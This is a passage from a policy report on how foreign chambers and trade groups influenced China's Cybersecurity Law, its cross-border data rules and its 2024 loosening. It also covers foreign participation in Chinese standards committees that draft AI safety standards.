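James Zimmerman, the chairman of AmCham China, said that the government had ignored most of the chambers' suggestions. In a statement on the day the law was adopted, he called it "a step backwards for innovation in China" (Zimmerman 2016), though he did credit the government with opening the drafting to public comment. The table broadly supports his complaint, but an association may exaggerate its failures as well as its successes, since a grievance also helps to recruit members. The US Trade Representative called the law's trade restrictions "far-reaching and onerous", though that office gets much of its information from the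 same companies.

Associations had more success with the rules that put the law into practice. On 11 April 2017 the CAC published a draft on moving data abroad, with comments due by 11 May, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The draft went beyond the law because it would have required every network operator, a term that could cover almost any company with a website, to store personal information and "important data" in China. The US Chamber of Commerce's China Center made a joint submission with AmCham China and the American chambers in Shanghai and South China.

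On 19 May, eight days after the deadline, the CAC held a meeting in Beijing and handed out a revised draft. Caixin Global's *Foreigners Get Minor Concessions in Cybersecurity Law* (2017) cites a US Chamber email that put attendance at about 100 representatives of foreign embassies, chambers and trade associations. *China to launch cybersecurity law despite concerns* (Dooley, 2017) puts it at some 200, including domestic companies. Zhao Zeliang, the official who had explained the suspension of the bank rules two years earlier, hosted the meeting. Participants told Dooley that Zhao promised to remove some of the wording that had met strong objections.

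The revised draft no longer required all network operators to store data in China, according to Covington's *China Releases Near-final Draft of Regulation on Cross-border Data Transfers* (2017). The CAC also dropped a provision requiring a regulator to assess any transfer of more than 1,000 gigabytes. The draft treated people as having consented to the transfer of their data when they made international calls, sent emails abroad or made cross-border purchases.

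The change on consent is the best evidence from this period that an association's argument influenced a text. In August 2016 the US-China Business Council complained that a Chinese citizen writing to relatives abroad, or a bank customer verifying a transaction at an overseas branch, might need a security assessment every time. The revised draft addressed nearly the same cases, though it relaxed the consent rule rather than the assessment requirement. However, these problems were obvious enough that any careful reader of the draft could have pointed them out.

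A second possible match is the meaning of "important data". The council had wanted a definition based strictly on national security, not commercial considerations. In a Q&A published on 31 May 2017, the CAC explained that the law covered data important to the country rather than to companies or individuals. However, a regulator can abandon an explanation in a Q&A far more easily than an article of law.

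Some of the May changes reduced people's protection. Companies would no longer have to tell people who was receiving their data, and the CAC deleted a requirement for a guardian's consent before a child's data went abroad. The revision also removed the limit of 60 working days on a regulator's assessment, which was bad for companies. The US Chamber told its members that the revision dealt with some of the concerns in the joint submission but that its potentially broad scope appeared "largely the same".

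The delay covered only the rules on data transfers. The revised draft gave companies until 31 December 2018 to comply with them, but the official position was that every provision of the law itself applied from 1 June 2017, as Dechert's *The Cyberspace Administration of China Clarifies the Cybersecurity Law* notes. The US-China Business Council had asked for a delay in 2016, and the European Chamber asked the government in 2017 to postpone the law or the relevant articles.

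The associations were asking for time when the CAC needed it too. One person who attended the meeting told Dooley that the regulator was unprepared to enforce the law, and a few days later the authorities issued 21 more draft standards for comment. Jake Parker of the US-China Business Council said that companies didn't have enough information to develop compliance practices. The CAC never finalised the 2017 draft, so the grace period had no legal force. The regulator didn't issue its final rules on transfer assessments until 2022.

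Security reviews became more detailed over the same years. In its *USCBC Comments on the Draft Revised Cybersecurity Review Measures*, the US-China Business Council accepted that all countries have legitimate concerns about the technology in critical infrastructure, but still asked for changes to the reviews. According to the European Chamber's *Meeting with Vice Minister of the CAC*, a CAC vice minister assured the chamber that the law would not block foreign companies' business and added that more rules or guidelines would follow.

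### Why the results differed

The bank rules faced opposition from large, powerful Chinese banks, which would have had to replace working systems and answer for any failures. As far as outsiders could see, no comparable group of Chinese companies campaigned against the Cybersecurity Law, and some Chinese technology companies stood to gain from rules that made foreign products harder to buy. The law was also harder to undo. Two agencies could suspend the bank rules, which were issued as a circular, by sending banks a notice. Undoing the law would have required another vote of the legislature and caused some embarrassment for the leadership, which had made cybersecurity a national priority.

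Economic leverage helps to explain the bank case, though it didn't come from threats to leave. Chinese banks couldn't easily replace IBM and Oracle, so they had a reason to resist the rules regardless of what the associations wrote.

As an explanation, American government pressure fits the Counterterrorism Law better than the other rules. It had much less effect on the Cybersecurity Law, even though Obama and Xi had agreed on principles for such rules in September 2015. China repeated that commitment at trade talks in Washington in November 2016, the month it adopted the law. China had promised only not to impose conditions based on a product's nationality "unnecessarily", and each government could judge for itself what was necessary. That left Chinese ministries more discretion than Hu's 2011 promise on procurement had.

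Officials were most open to argument on details. The consent rule and the 1,000-gigabyte trigger were easy to change because neither was essential to what the CAC wanted. For AI, this suggests that associations could help correct a badly designed testing or reporting requirement once a regulator has decided to have one.

### Would the drafts have weakened security?

The 46 groups told Premier Li that the drafts would "weaken security and separate China from the global digital economy". Some of their objections are technically sound on security grounds, and others were mainly about sales or costs.

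The objection to filing encryption keys was sound, because a government store of keys would be an obvious target and anyone who broke into it could read the data of every user whose keys were there. The argument was not just a way to protect sales in China, since American technology companies were making a similar case for encryption against their own government at the time, as Orrick noted.

Requiring domestic encryption was also questionable. Cryptographers trust an algorithm after many outsiders have tried and failed to break it, and a separate Chinese version of a product gives its maker more code to maintain and more places to make mistakes. A Chinese algorithm can earn the same trust if its designers publish it and outsiders test it, so the problem is more the requirement than Chinese algorithms themselves. The US-China Business Council noted that global standards had gone through years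 of testing, but it opposed local encryption mostly because of the risk to companies' intellectual property.

It gave the same reason for opposing source-code disclosure, where the security argument is weaker than the associations implied. An archive of the code behind the whole banking system would certainly attract attackers. But well-designed software should stay secure even when attackers can read its code, and much trusted software is public. Inspection can also reveal hidden access of the kind Chinese officials feared after Snowden. Filing copies with a regulator was a bad way to get that benefit, because inspection on the supplier's premises would have kept most of it and avoided most of the danger.

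The council's best point concerned penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to try to break into its own network. The 2016 draft required operators of critical infrastructure to check their security every year, but it also banned network intrusion without an exception for authorised tests. The council proposed an exception where the network's operator had given permission. The adopted law bans "illegal" intrusion, which seems to leave room for such tests. The council also wanted companies to have time to fix a flaw before telling users about it, because early disclosure helps attackers. That is standard practice among security researchers, although it also gives slow companies an excuse to delay.

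Whether storing data in China improves security depends on whose security is in question. The council wrote that local storage would not reduce the risk of breaches from abroad and could cut local systems off from global monitoring, so companies would notice a theft later. This is plausible for a multinational with a good security team. The 46 groups went further and told Li that local storage had "no additional security benefits". This claim leaves out access by American intelligence agencies through American companies, the threat that had prompted much of the policy. Local storage might make such access somewhat harder, while making it easier for the Chinese authorities to reach the same data.

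The claim that security reviews would keep Chinese companies from buying the best products assumed that the best products were foreign, which the associations' members wanted customers to believe. Chinese banks made much the same complaint about domestic equipment. Their complaint is useful evidence because they had nothing to sell, although they did want to avoid blame and expense.

A few of the council's requests would probably have made networks less secure. The draft required operators to keep network logs, the records of who connected and what happened, for six months. The council wanted to limit this to logs "directly related to security incidents" to ease the burden on companies. But companies often discover an intrusion long after it began, and until then nobody knows which logs relate to it. The council also wanted to exclude internal corporate networks from the law's definition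 of a network operator, partly because of costs and partly because companies might otherwise have to monitor their employees. Attackers often break into corporate networks, so this exclusion would have left a large gap in the law.

The associations also chose their arguments to suit the reader. In BusinessEurope's *Chinese regulation regarding the deployment of ICT technology in the banking sector* (2015), European groups told the European commissioners that China's banking IT market would be worth more than €18 billion by 2017 and that the rules could be disguised support for local industry. Seven weeks later, the 31 associations, including DIGITALEUROPE, told the party's cyberspace group that such policies would leave "Chinese networks less secure". The two arguments are compatible, but only the one for Chinese readers put security near the centre.

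Surveillance and censorship got little attention in the business submissions. Amnesty International's *China*, a submission on the first draft, warned that the law would legalise both in the name of national security. The US-China Business Council asked for limits on the help companies must give investigators, but its requests on the duty to stop users from spreading banned information were mainly for clearer standards and protection from lawsuits by those users. Foreign companies that host users' content in China have to comply with censorship, so their associations had more to gain from legal protection than from opposing censorship on principle.

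Incident reporting and yearly security checks are the parts of the Cybersecurity Law that most resemble AI safety practices. Both were already in the 2016 draft when the council commented on it. The council wanted a clearer scope for incident reporting and a looser deadline than "promptly". It also wanted the law to allow the tests that make yearly checks useful. This last request would have improved a safety practice, and the council may have made it because it would have placed almost no burden on its members.

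## The loosening of China's data export rules

In 2022 and 2023 the CAC finalised strict rules on moving data abroad, despite having shown foreign associations a softer draft in 2017. It loosened the rules in March 2024, after foreign chambers had complained at length about the cost. This is probably the chambers' clearest success with the CAC, although several other pressures also favoured loosening.

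### The rules before 2024

In 2021 China added a Data Security Law and a Personal Information Protection Law to the Cybersecurity Law. As the law firm Reed Smith explains, the three laws give companies three ways to send regulated data out of the country:

- **Security assessment:** the company examines the risks of the transfer and then applies for a government review, which the CAC's provincial office begins and its national office finishes.
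- **Standard contract:** the company and the foreign recipient sign terms that the CAC has written, and the company files the contract with the provincial office.
- **Certification:** a specialist firm that the CAC has designated vouches for the way the company protects personal data.

The security assessment is the most demanding. Under the CAC's Security Assessment Measures of July 2022, a company needed one to export any "important data", which the CAC had loosely explained in 2017 as data important to the country. It also needed one to export any personal data if it operated critical infrastructure, handled data on more than a million people, or had sent abroad the personal data of 100,000 people or the sensitive data of 10,000 since 1 January of the previous year. Sensitive data generally includes passport details, bank accounts, fingerprints and medical records, according to the law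 firm WilmerHale (2024).

A company below all these thresholds still had to sign a standard contract or get certified, because the rules had no exemptions. In principle, a factory needed one or the other to give its foreign parent a single employee's phone number.

Bloomberg Law's *China Loosens Cross-Border Data Rules on Business Pressure* (2024) reports that companies from hotel groups to banks faced slow approvals and worried that even telling headquarters about a new hire might break the rules. The German chamber AHK Greater China's *Flash Survey February 2024* (2024) found that only 8% of the companies that had applied had passed the review. Half of the applicants named unclear requirements and difficulty checking the status of their application as major concerns. Of all respondents, 38% didn't think the law applied to them, but some were probably wrong, since most companies with staff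 in China and a parent in Germany send some personal data home.

### How the CAC changed course

In July 2023 the European Chamber (2023) sent evidence of the problem from its car, banking, insurance, logistics and cybersecurity working groups to the EU's delegation in China. In August the State Council published a plan to attract foreign investment. According to WilmerHale's *China Issues Policy to Further Boost Foreign Investment* (2023), the plan promised eligible foreign companies a "green lane" for security assessments and let Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong draw up lists of "ordinary data" that could flow freely.

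The chamber then raised data transfers with two senior EU officials who were in China for talks. It met Věra Jourová on 18 September (European Chamber, *Luncheon with Vice-President Jourova*, 2023) and Valdis Dombrovskis on 25 September, just before he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. On 28 September the CAC published draft rules that exempted many everyday transfers.

The chamber welcomed the draft in its comments of 15 October and asked for more detail. Later that month it put 19 questions to 762 of its more than 1,700 member companies, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s data regulations need more ‘clarity’, EU companies say in survey*. The chamber published the results on 15 November in *European Businesses Call for More Clarity in China’s Data Regulations* (2023). The rules had raised compliance costs for 59% of companies, 30% had to undergo a security assessment for at least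 some of their entities, and 41% were under pressure to move their data, IT systems or operations into China.

GRC World Forums reported that a third of companies thought failing an assessment could cost them several million euros, and over 10% put the figure in the hundreds of millions. These are the companies' own guesses about rules they wanted the government to change, so they are better evidence of how worried the companies were than of what failing would cost.

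The chamber's main argument was that 96% of the transfers went to companies' own headquarters or regional offices, where the data could have the same protection as in China. That is a reasonable point about theft and carelessness, but it doesn't address access by foreign governments, because data in a Paris or New York headquarters is subject to French or American law.

The CAC adopted the final text on 28 November 2023. Nine days later, at the EU-China summit, European Commission President von der Leyen welcomed China's willingness to set up a mechanism to clarify the rules (*Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference*). The CAC did not publish the text until 22 March 2024, and WilmerHale could find no clear reason for the delay. In the meantime, more than 20% of the companies in the German chamber's survey were waiting for the final version before fulfilling their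 reporting obligations.

### The old and new thresholds

The table compares the 2022 measures and the accompanying 2023 rules on standard contracts with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024). "Paperwork" means a standard contract or certification, whichever the company prefers.

| What a company sends abroad | Rules of 2022 and 2023 | Rules from 22 March 2024 |
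|---|---|---|
| Important data | Assessment | Assessment, but only if regulators have notified the company or publicly listed the data as important |
| Personal data, if the company operates critical infrastructure | Assessment | Assessment |
| Personal data, if the company handles data on more than 1 million people | Assessment, however little it sends | No separate trigger |
| Personal data that isn't sensitive | Assessment from 100,000 people, paperwork below that | Assessment from 1 million people, paperwork from 100,000, nothing below that |
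| Sensitive personal data | Assessment from 10,000 people, paperwork below that | Assessment from 10,000 people, paperwork below that |
| Start of the count | 1 January of the previous year | 1 January of the current year |

The 2024 provisions also exempt some transfers whatever their volume. A company may send personal data abroad without assessment or paperwork if the transfer is necessary for a contract with that person, such as a hotel booking, a parcel delivery or a bank payment. The same exemption covers staff records needed to manage employees across borders under lawful workplace rules and collective contracts, and data needed in emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or property. Companies may also re-export foreign personal data that they only processed in China.

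Suppose an international hotel group sends its headquarters the records of 3,000 staff and 60,000 new guests every year. It doesn't operate critical infrastructure, it handles data on fewer than a million people, and none of the data is sensitive.

Under the old rules, the group would have needed a standard contract or certification in the first year, because 63,000 people is below 100,000. But the count ran from January of the previous year. In August of the second year, after another 37,000 guest records, the total would have passed 100,000 and the group would have needed a security assessment. If the records had included passport numbers, the group would have reached the 10,000 limit for sensitive data by about the end of February of the first year.

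Under the new rules, the group needs neither. The exemptions for bookings and staff management should cover most of its transfers. Even without them, its count of 63,000 is below the 100,000 threshold, and the count resets each January.

The loosening helps the group less with sensitive data. Reed Smith thought it unclear whether the staff exemption covers bank or health details. If it doesn't, the group needs a contract or certification to export those details for its 3,000 employees. The group also still needs a security assessment if headquarters wants 60,000 guests' passport numbers for a marketing database, since no booking requires that transfer.

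### How much was the chambers' doing?

Analysts gave foreign business much of the credit at the time. Tom Nunlist of Trivium, a consultancy, told Bloomberg Law that the government made the change in response to foreign companies' complaints. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote in *Cross-border data flows + "Low altitude economy" + Foreign investment* that the appeals of foreign lobbies "seem to have been heard".

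The staff exemption is the best evidence in the text itself. Staff records were the personal data that European companies most often sent abroad, and sending them to a foreign headquarters mainly matters to foreign companies. A Chinese platform that wanted looser rules for its own business would have had little reason to ask for this exemption.

The chamber's survey can't have produced the relaxations that the final text kept from the draft, because it came after the draft. The December summit can't explain the final text either, because the CAC had already adopted it. European officials had raised the subject in September, but the agreement Jourová reached concerned non-personal data, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. Most of the CAC's new exemptions concern personal data. European diplomacy better explains the separate EU-China mechanism on data flows,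 which began meeting in August 2024.

The decline in foreign investment was probably the main reason the CAC acted when it did. Investment fell by 4% in the first seven months of 2023, and China's State Council published that figure alongside its August plan, which promised easier data transfers before the CAC had released a draft. The provisions' release date suggests the same motive, since the CAC published them on the eve of the China Development Forum, where the government was expecting the heads of Apple, Pfizer and FedEx. It also changed the title from "Regulating and Promoting" data flows to "Promoting and Regulating" them. The forum may explain why the CAC released the provisions that Friday, but not their content, which the CAC had adopted four months before.

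The US-China Business Council was already complaining in 2016 about checks on everyday data transfers, yet the CAC's 2022 measures included no relief for them. By 2023 the argument was much the same, but investment was falling and the State Council wanted results. This suggests that falling investment made a difference, though by 2023 companies were also paying costs that had been hypothetical in 2016.

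This was economic leverage that associations don't control. Only 2% of companies in the European Chamber's survey had shifted investment elsewhere as a direct result of the data rules. Investors were holding back for many reasons, and no chamber could have offered to bring them back in exchange for an exemption. The chambers could, however, tell a government worried about investment which rules to change. Plausibly, falling investment led the CAC to loosen some rules, and the chambers' complaints influenced which ones.

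Chinese companies gained as well. The exemptions for cross-border shopping, deliveries and payments help Chinese online retailers that sell abroad, and the European Chamber's *Cybersecurity Compliance Series XV* described the new rules as helpful to local companies "with overseas needs". The exemption for processing foreign data in China helps Chinese outsourcing firms. The CAC may also have wanted a higher threshold to reduce its own backlog. It had taken on the review of a huge number of routine transfers, and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University expected "far fewer" organisations to need reviews after the change.

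### What stayed strict, up to late 2026

The CAC still hasn't settled what "important data" means. In the chamber's survey, 81% of companies had wanted a clearer definition. Instead, a company may treat its data as unimportant until a regulator notifies it otherwise or publishes a rule that covers it. This presumption is valuable in daily business, but any ministry can narrow it by publishing a new catalogue.

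Regulators have since been filling in the catalogues. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory, 2026), by a consultant on digital trade, describes a TC260 standard of March 2024 that ministries must follow when they classify data, and MIIT guidelines for industrial data that took effect in April 2025. In January 2026 the CAC drafted a classification for financial data with a new subcategory, "Sensitive General Data". The new classification would effectively replace the central bank's system, so banks may have to reclassify their data.

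Finance, drug and car companies gained least from the 2024 loosening. Nunlist and MERICS both expected large multinationals in these sectors to keep facing reviews, since they export a lot of personal data. Drug companies have a particular problem because medical records are sensitive. Unless another exemption applies, a clinical trial with 200 patients needs a contract or certification before the patients' personal data can leave the country, and one with 10,000 needs an assessment. Two days before the provisions came out, Fortune (2024) reported a warning that data rules were making clinical trials "impossible", but the provisions included nothing aimed at trials.

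Local governments have loosened the rules further. The 2024 provisions let free trade zones, areas with lighter regulation, write "negative lists" of the data that still needs an assessment or paperwork before export. Companies in a zone can export any data not on its list without these steps. Shanghai expanded its negative-list system in May 2026, which made compliance easier for foreign companies, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026). A zone's list doesn't apply to companies outside it.

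Enforcement, meanwhile, has become tougher. Cory notes that in September 2025 Chinese authorities penalised Dior for sending personal data to its French parent without approval, an internal transfer of the kind the European Chamber had called low-risk. Chinese companies are targets too. In July 2026 China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) reported that Ctrip, a Chinese travel company, had been fined 10 million yuan for illegally exporting personal data. The two cases suggest that the CAC still punishes transfers that break the rules, even though it no longer checks many transfers in advance.

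The chambers are still complaining, though about narrower things. European Chamber members from car parts, pharmaceuticals, manufacturing and cybersecurity described the remaining transfer problems to a Shanghai vice mayor (European Chamber's *Participation in the Shanghai Vice Mayor Roundtable on Cross-border Data Transfer (CBDT)*). In the Chamber's 2026 survey, 68% of companies said doing business in China had become harder in the past year, according to China Briefing's *European Business in China*. That share fell for the first time since 2021, but ambiguous and inconsistently applied rules were still among the main complaints.

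### What happened to the protections

Companies kept most of their duties towards the people whose data they export. A company must tell these people about the transfer, get their individual consent where the law requires it, and assess the effect on their privacy. It must also report security incidents to the authorities. The CAC removed the advance check for transfers that are below the new thresholds or within an exemption.

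How much protection the loosening removed depends on how good the checks were. A review that 8% of applicants had passed was probably delaying transfers more than improving them. But 31% of the companies in the European Chamber's survey said that complying with the rules had strengthened their data protection. The chamber deserves some credit for publishing this, because it's an argument against loosening the rules too far.

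The CAC tightened the exemption for small transfers in one way between the draft and the final text, by excluding sensitive data. MERICS reported that the cut-off for the exemption had gone up from 10,000 people to 100,000, and the lower figure must be the draft's, since the rules in force had no cut-off. The law firm Han Kun considered the sharper line between sensitive and ordinary data the biggest change from the draft, and WilmerHale expected multinationals to send less sensitive data abroad because of it. The chamber had been asking for broader exemptions, so the regulator deserves the credit for this protection.

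The requests the European Chamber publicised in 2023 were for exemptions, clearer definitions and more time. Clearer definitions can help protect data, since a company can't take special care of data it can't identify, but none of these requests would have given companies a new duty to their customers or staff. The case is strong evidence that business groups can help get a costly rule loosened when a government already wants to please investors. It provides very little evidence about whether they can get a protection added, because they weren't trying to.

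The chamber came closest to carrying a norm after the provisions were published. In April 2024 CAC officials explained the new rules to its members in Beijing, and the chamber's representatives offered to help publicise and interpret them industry by industry (European Chamber's *Data Export Security Compliance Policy Interpretation Meeting* (2024)). Members that understand their remaining duties are more likely to carry them out. An association could explain an AI testing requirement to developers in the same way.

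## Foreign companies inside Chinese standards committees

The chambers argued about the data export rules from outside, after the CAC had drafted them. A company with a seat on a standards committee can argue earlier, while engineers and officials are still deciding what to require. These committees are probably the most direct way for companies to bring an AI safety practice into Chinese rules, because their documents specify what developers should test and record and when they should shut a system down.

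### From proposal to requirement

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the country's market regulator, runs the national standards system through technical committees, including TC260 and TC28. TC28 covers information technology and has a subcommittee for AI in general. The secretariats of both committees sit in the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to MIIT (Zhu 2024, *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*).

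A standard starts as a proposal from a ministry, a company or a research institute. If SAC approves the project, one organisation leads the drafting with help from others. The drafters circulate a text for comment, revise it and send it to the committee, whose members vote. SAC then publishes the result. The state sets the direction, but Zhu found that research institutes and private companies had drafted all of China's national AI standards.

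TC260 can draft standards quickly. In September 2025 it published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which proposed grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. Ten days later it invited organisations to help turn the idea into a formal standard, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China (SESEC), a project that European institutions fund to follow Chinese standards, published the agenda of TC260's next big meeting, which lists the standard as a draft for comment by the start of April 2026 (SESEC (2026)). A company that waited for the comment period would have missed about six months of drafting.

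Most national standards are "recommended" rather than mandatory, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) wrote in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* that standards tied to domestic policy act more like regulation, because officials can audit companies against them even when they aren't formally binding. Naomi Wilson of ITI told a US congressional commission in March 2020 that the government often treats recommended standards as mandatory. Officials can also turn a guide into a standard. TC28's AI subcommittee is writing guides on how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) should communicate, and its experts expect that some may become voluntary or even mandatory standards after a trial period, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

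A standard can describe a safety practice in much more detail than a law. Under one TC260 proposal, AI services would have to let users opt out, within four clicks, of having their data used for training. The CAC has also proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. It covers how an agent identifies itself, which tools it may use, when a human must step in, what logs the operator keeps, and how to stop the agent in an emergency (SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026)). If a law required agents to be controllable, an inspector would still need something like this standard to check whether they were.

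Detailed standards don't always come out at the same time as the regulations they support. The rule on AI companions is already in force, but TC260's AI security group doesn't expect the accompanying mandatory standard to be approved until April 2027. Wilson described the opposite problem, in which a standard comes out before the regulation is final and companies don't know how to apply it.

### How foreign companies got seats

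An early dispute over standards concerned WAPI, a Chinese security system for Wi-Fi that was incompatible with the international one. In 2003 the government announced that Wi-Fi equipment sold in China would have to use it. Only a small group of Chinese companies had the encryption algorithm, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with competitors to get it. Intel said it would stop supplying Wi-Fi chips to China when the requirement took effect, and members of the US cabinet complained to Beijing. In April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

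WAPI is a clearer case of economic leverage than the procurement dispute, since a supplier openly threatened to withdraw a product that Chinese computer makers needed. But Washington also applied pressure, and WAPI was incompatible with global technology. Wilson cites it and TD-SCDMA, China's home-grown 3G standard, as cases where such incompatibility made a standard hard to adopt even inside China. TD-SCDMA also slowed the country's move to 4G. Chinese companies therefore had their own reasons to want standards compatible with everyone else's.

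Foreign companies got their first full seats on TC260 in January 2016, when the committee grew from 48 members to 81. Four joined at committee level, according to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*. They were Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and IBM, which had been observers and could now help with drafting (Telecompaper's *China cybersecurity body welcomes foreign tech companies* (2016)).

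Nobody has shown why China let them in. The US-China Business Council asked for a right to help write standards seven months after the four companies joined, so its request can't be the reason. China did admit them after the disputes over the bank rules and the Counterterrorism Law, and after the cyber agreement between Obama and Xi in September 2015. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations said in SC Magazine's *China allows foreign tech firms to participate in creating cybersecurity standards* that the change had more to do with fears that using cybersecurity standards to shut out Western companies would eventually hurt China's own competitiveness. At the January meeting, the head of China's standards regulator told members to increase the adoption of Chinese standards abroad, which foreign members could help with.

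Two laws then widened access on paper. A 2017 revision of the Standardization Law encouraged companies and other organisations to take part in standards work, and allowed "social organisations", such as Chinese industry associations, to issue their own standards. The Foreign Investment Law of 2019 opened the technical committees to foreign participants on equal terms. Wilson called the clause a notable response to foreign industry's criticism. ITI had an interest in reading it that way, but the business council had asked for such a right three years earlier, and a Chinese company would have had no reason to ask for it. Foreign lobbying is therefore a plausible cause, though the trade talks with Washington could explain both this clause and the one on trade secrets.

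### What a seat allows

A full member sees drafts early and can comment on them, supply experts to write them, and vote. But four companies out of 81 members can't block anything, and officials run the committee. The 2016 chairman was a vice minister of the CAC, and the seven vice chairmen came from the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the State Secrecy Bureau and other state bodies.

Foreign companies could not take part in some of the most important work. The US Trade Representative complained in its reports to Congress that TC260 kept them out of its working group on encryption, the subject on which Chinese standards differ most from international ones. Wilson said that many important committees excluded foreign companies from decisions and approvals. US export controls were another obstacle, because companies worried about what they could lawfully discuss with sanctioned Chinese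 firms.

Speed and language are practical barriers. Before the Foreign Investment Law, according to Wilson, a company had to be able to take part in all of a committee's work to join, and that could mean reviewing hundreds of pages of Chinese technical text at one meeting. A large company with engineers in Beijing can do this, but a small one usually can't. In April 2026 the market regulator put 2,613 translated national standards online for free (Xinhua's *China offers 2,613 national standards in foreign languages for free online* (2026)). The translations help companies comply with finished standards, but companies that want to influence a standard need to read its drafts.

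In March 2026 TC260 set up an AI security group, Working Group 9. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the national cyber emergency centre, CAICT and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The group had 89 member organisations in April, including the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm.

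OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the foreign members that SESEC names. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so they would gain little from sitting on a committee that sets requirements for the Chinese market, but they are among the companies with the most experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft and Amazon know a good deal about this testing too, because they develop models and sell access to other companies' models outside China. Whether they bring that knowledge to Working Group 9 depends on whom they send. A compliance manager whose job is to protect cloud sales will probably not propose new tests.

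### What the seats have changed

In 2018 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business in China*. The paper counted nearly 300 new Chinese cybersecurity standards and found that they had made China a harder market for foreign companies. The four companies had joined TC260 two years earlier, so membership hadn't solved the problem. But a count can't show whether the foreign members improved any of the texts, or what the standards would have looked like without them.

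Wilson, using a different measure, estimated that only about a third of SAC's national standards were adopted from international ones, and that China was incorporating international standards less than before. Her figure comes from a 2019 report by the US-China Business Council, so one business group was quoting another. It also doesn't separate standards that China adopted unchanged from those it modified, for example by requiring Chinese encryption. A company that sells encrypted products may find the modified version almost as troublesome as a purely Chinese standard.

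The Chinese government's 2021 strategy set a target of aligning 85% of domestic standards with international ones. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) points out that China could do this either by adopting international standards at home or by getting its own standards accepted internationally. Either way, a company in China would find the same rules at home and abroad. The difference matters more for the spread of safety norms, because in the second case the norms would be travelling out of China.

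Adoption rates are a poor measure of what foreign companies achieve on a committee. SAC can copy an international standard with no foreign company in the room, and a foreign member can fix a bad clause in a standard that has no international equivalent. Comparing successive drafts with the comments that foreign members submitted would give better evidence, but committees don't usually publish those comments. Lists of drafters help somewhat. Siemens, for example, was the only foreign company that helped to develop the first two of three national standards on large AI models published in December 2025. Those two set general requirements and testing methods, and CESI presents the series as China's first national framework for evaluating large models. Siemens's industrial customers need to know whether a model will work reliably in a factory, so the company had a commercial reason to care about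 testing, though probably not about testing for biological weapons risks.

### Who wrote TC260's AI documents

Foreign companies were involved in Chinese AI standards early on. The Chinese units of IBM, Intel and Panasonic were among about 30 contributors to the 2018 white paper in which CESI set out the country's plans for AI standards. Ding and colleagues noted that no major civil society groups contributed, although such groups were leading similar discussions in the United States.

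The foreign contribution is much harder to find in the documents that matter most for generative AI. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) lists five major risks of training data and model outputs: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial law, infringement of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specific services such as medical advice. The list does not include dangerous capabilities. TC260 took the five risks directly from the 2023 generative AI rule, as Zhu explains. The CAC had therefore decided which risks counted before drafting began, and a foreign member could at most have influenced how developers had to test for them.

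TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 with an official English translation and said that it wanted to promote consensus among governments, companies, researchers and others (TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024)). Sheehan and Singer think the main audience was still domestic, because the framework soon led to Chinese standards. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and the ones on labelling AI content are now in force.

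The three versions show how the drafters' concerns have changed:

- **Version 1.0 (2024)** divided risks into those inherent in AI systems and those that arise from their use, and gave separate advice to developers, service providers and users.
- **Version 2.0 (2025)** added wider social risks such as job losses and introduced five risk levels from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.
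- **Version 3.0 (2026)** added a long appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Its preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, and that models already show signs of improving themselves in ways that might outrun human control (TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026)).

The second version contains the closest matches to foreign documents. Its drafters warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed excluding sensitive data on these subjects from training. They also discussed loss of human control and suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. OpenAI and Anthropic had published risk frameworks covering weapons and loss of control in 2023. Sheehan and Singer compare the Chinese framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, but expect China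 to turn its version into binding requirements much faster.

Chinese organisations appear to have written all this themselves. Sheehan and Singer describe the contributors to version 2.0 as government-linked technical bodies, leading labs, universities and companies, naming only Alibaba and Huawei among the companies. The official announcement of version 3.0 credits the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC data centre, research institutes and unnamed companies (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). A foreign company could be among the unnamed ones, but there is no evidence of it.

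The resemblance to Western frameworks is weak evidence of foreign members' influence, because Western labs publish their frameworks online, and Chinese academics read them and meet the people who wrote them. The resemblance is also closer on dangers than on countermeasures. Version 2.0 includes the risk that criminals could train malicious versions of models with published weights, but its only remedy is that developers should do more to assess how flaws spread from one model to another. Companies that have tried to make safeguards work could help most with this kind of gap.

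Working Group 9 is now drafting standards that would benefit from that experience. Some participants have objected that "intelligent agent" has no clear definition, that the technology is immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation. The first objection could improve the mandatory agent standard, while the last is a reason to delay or weaken it. Foreign members could raise either, and the record of the Cybersecurity Law suggests that many would raise both.

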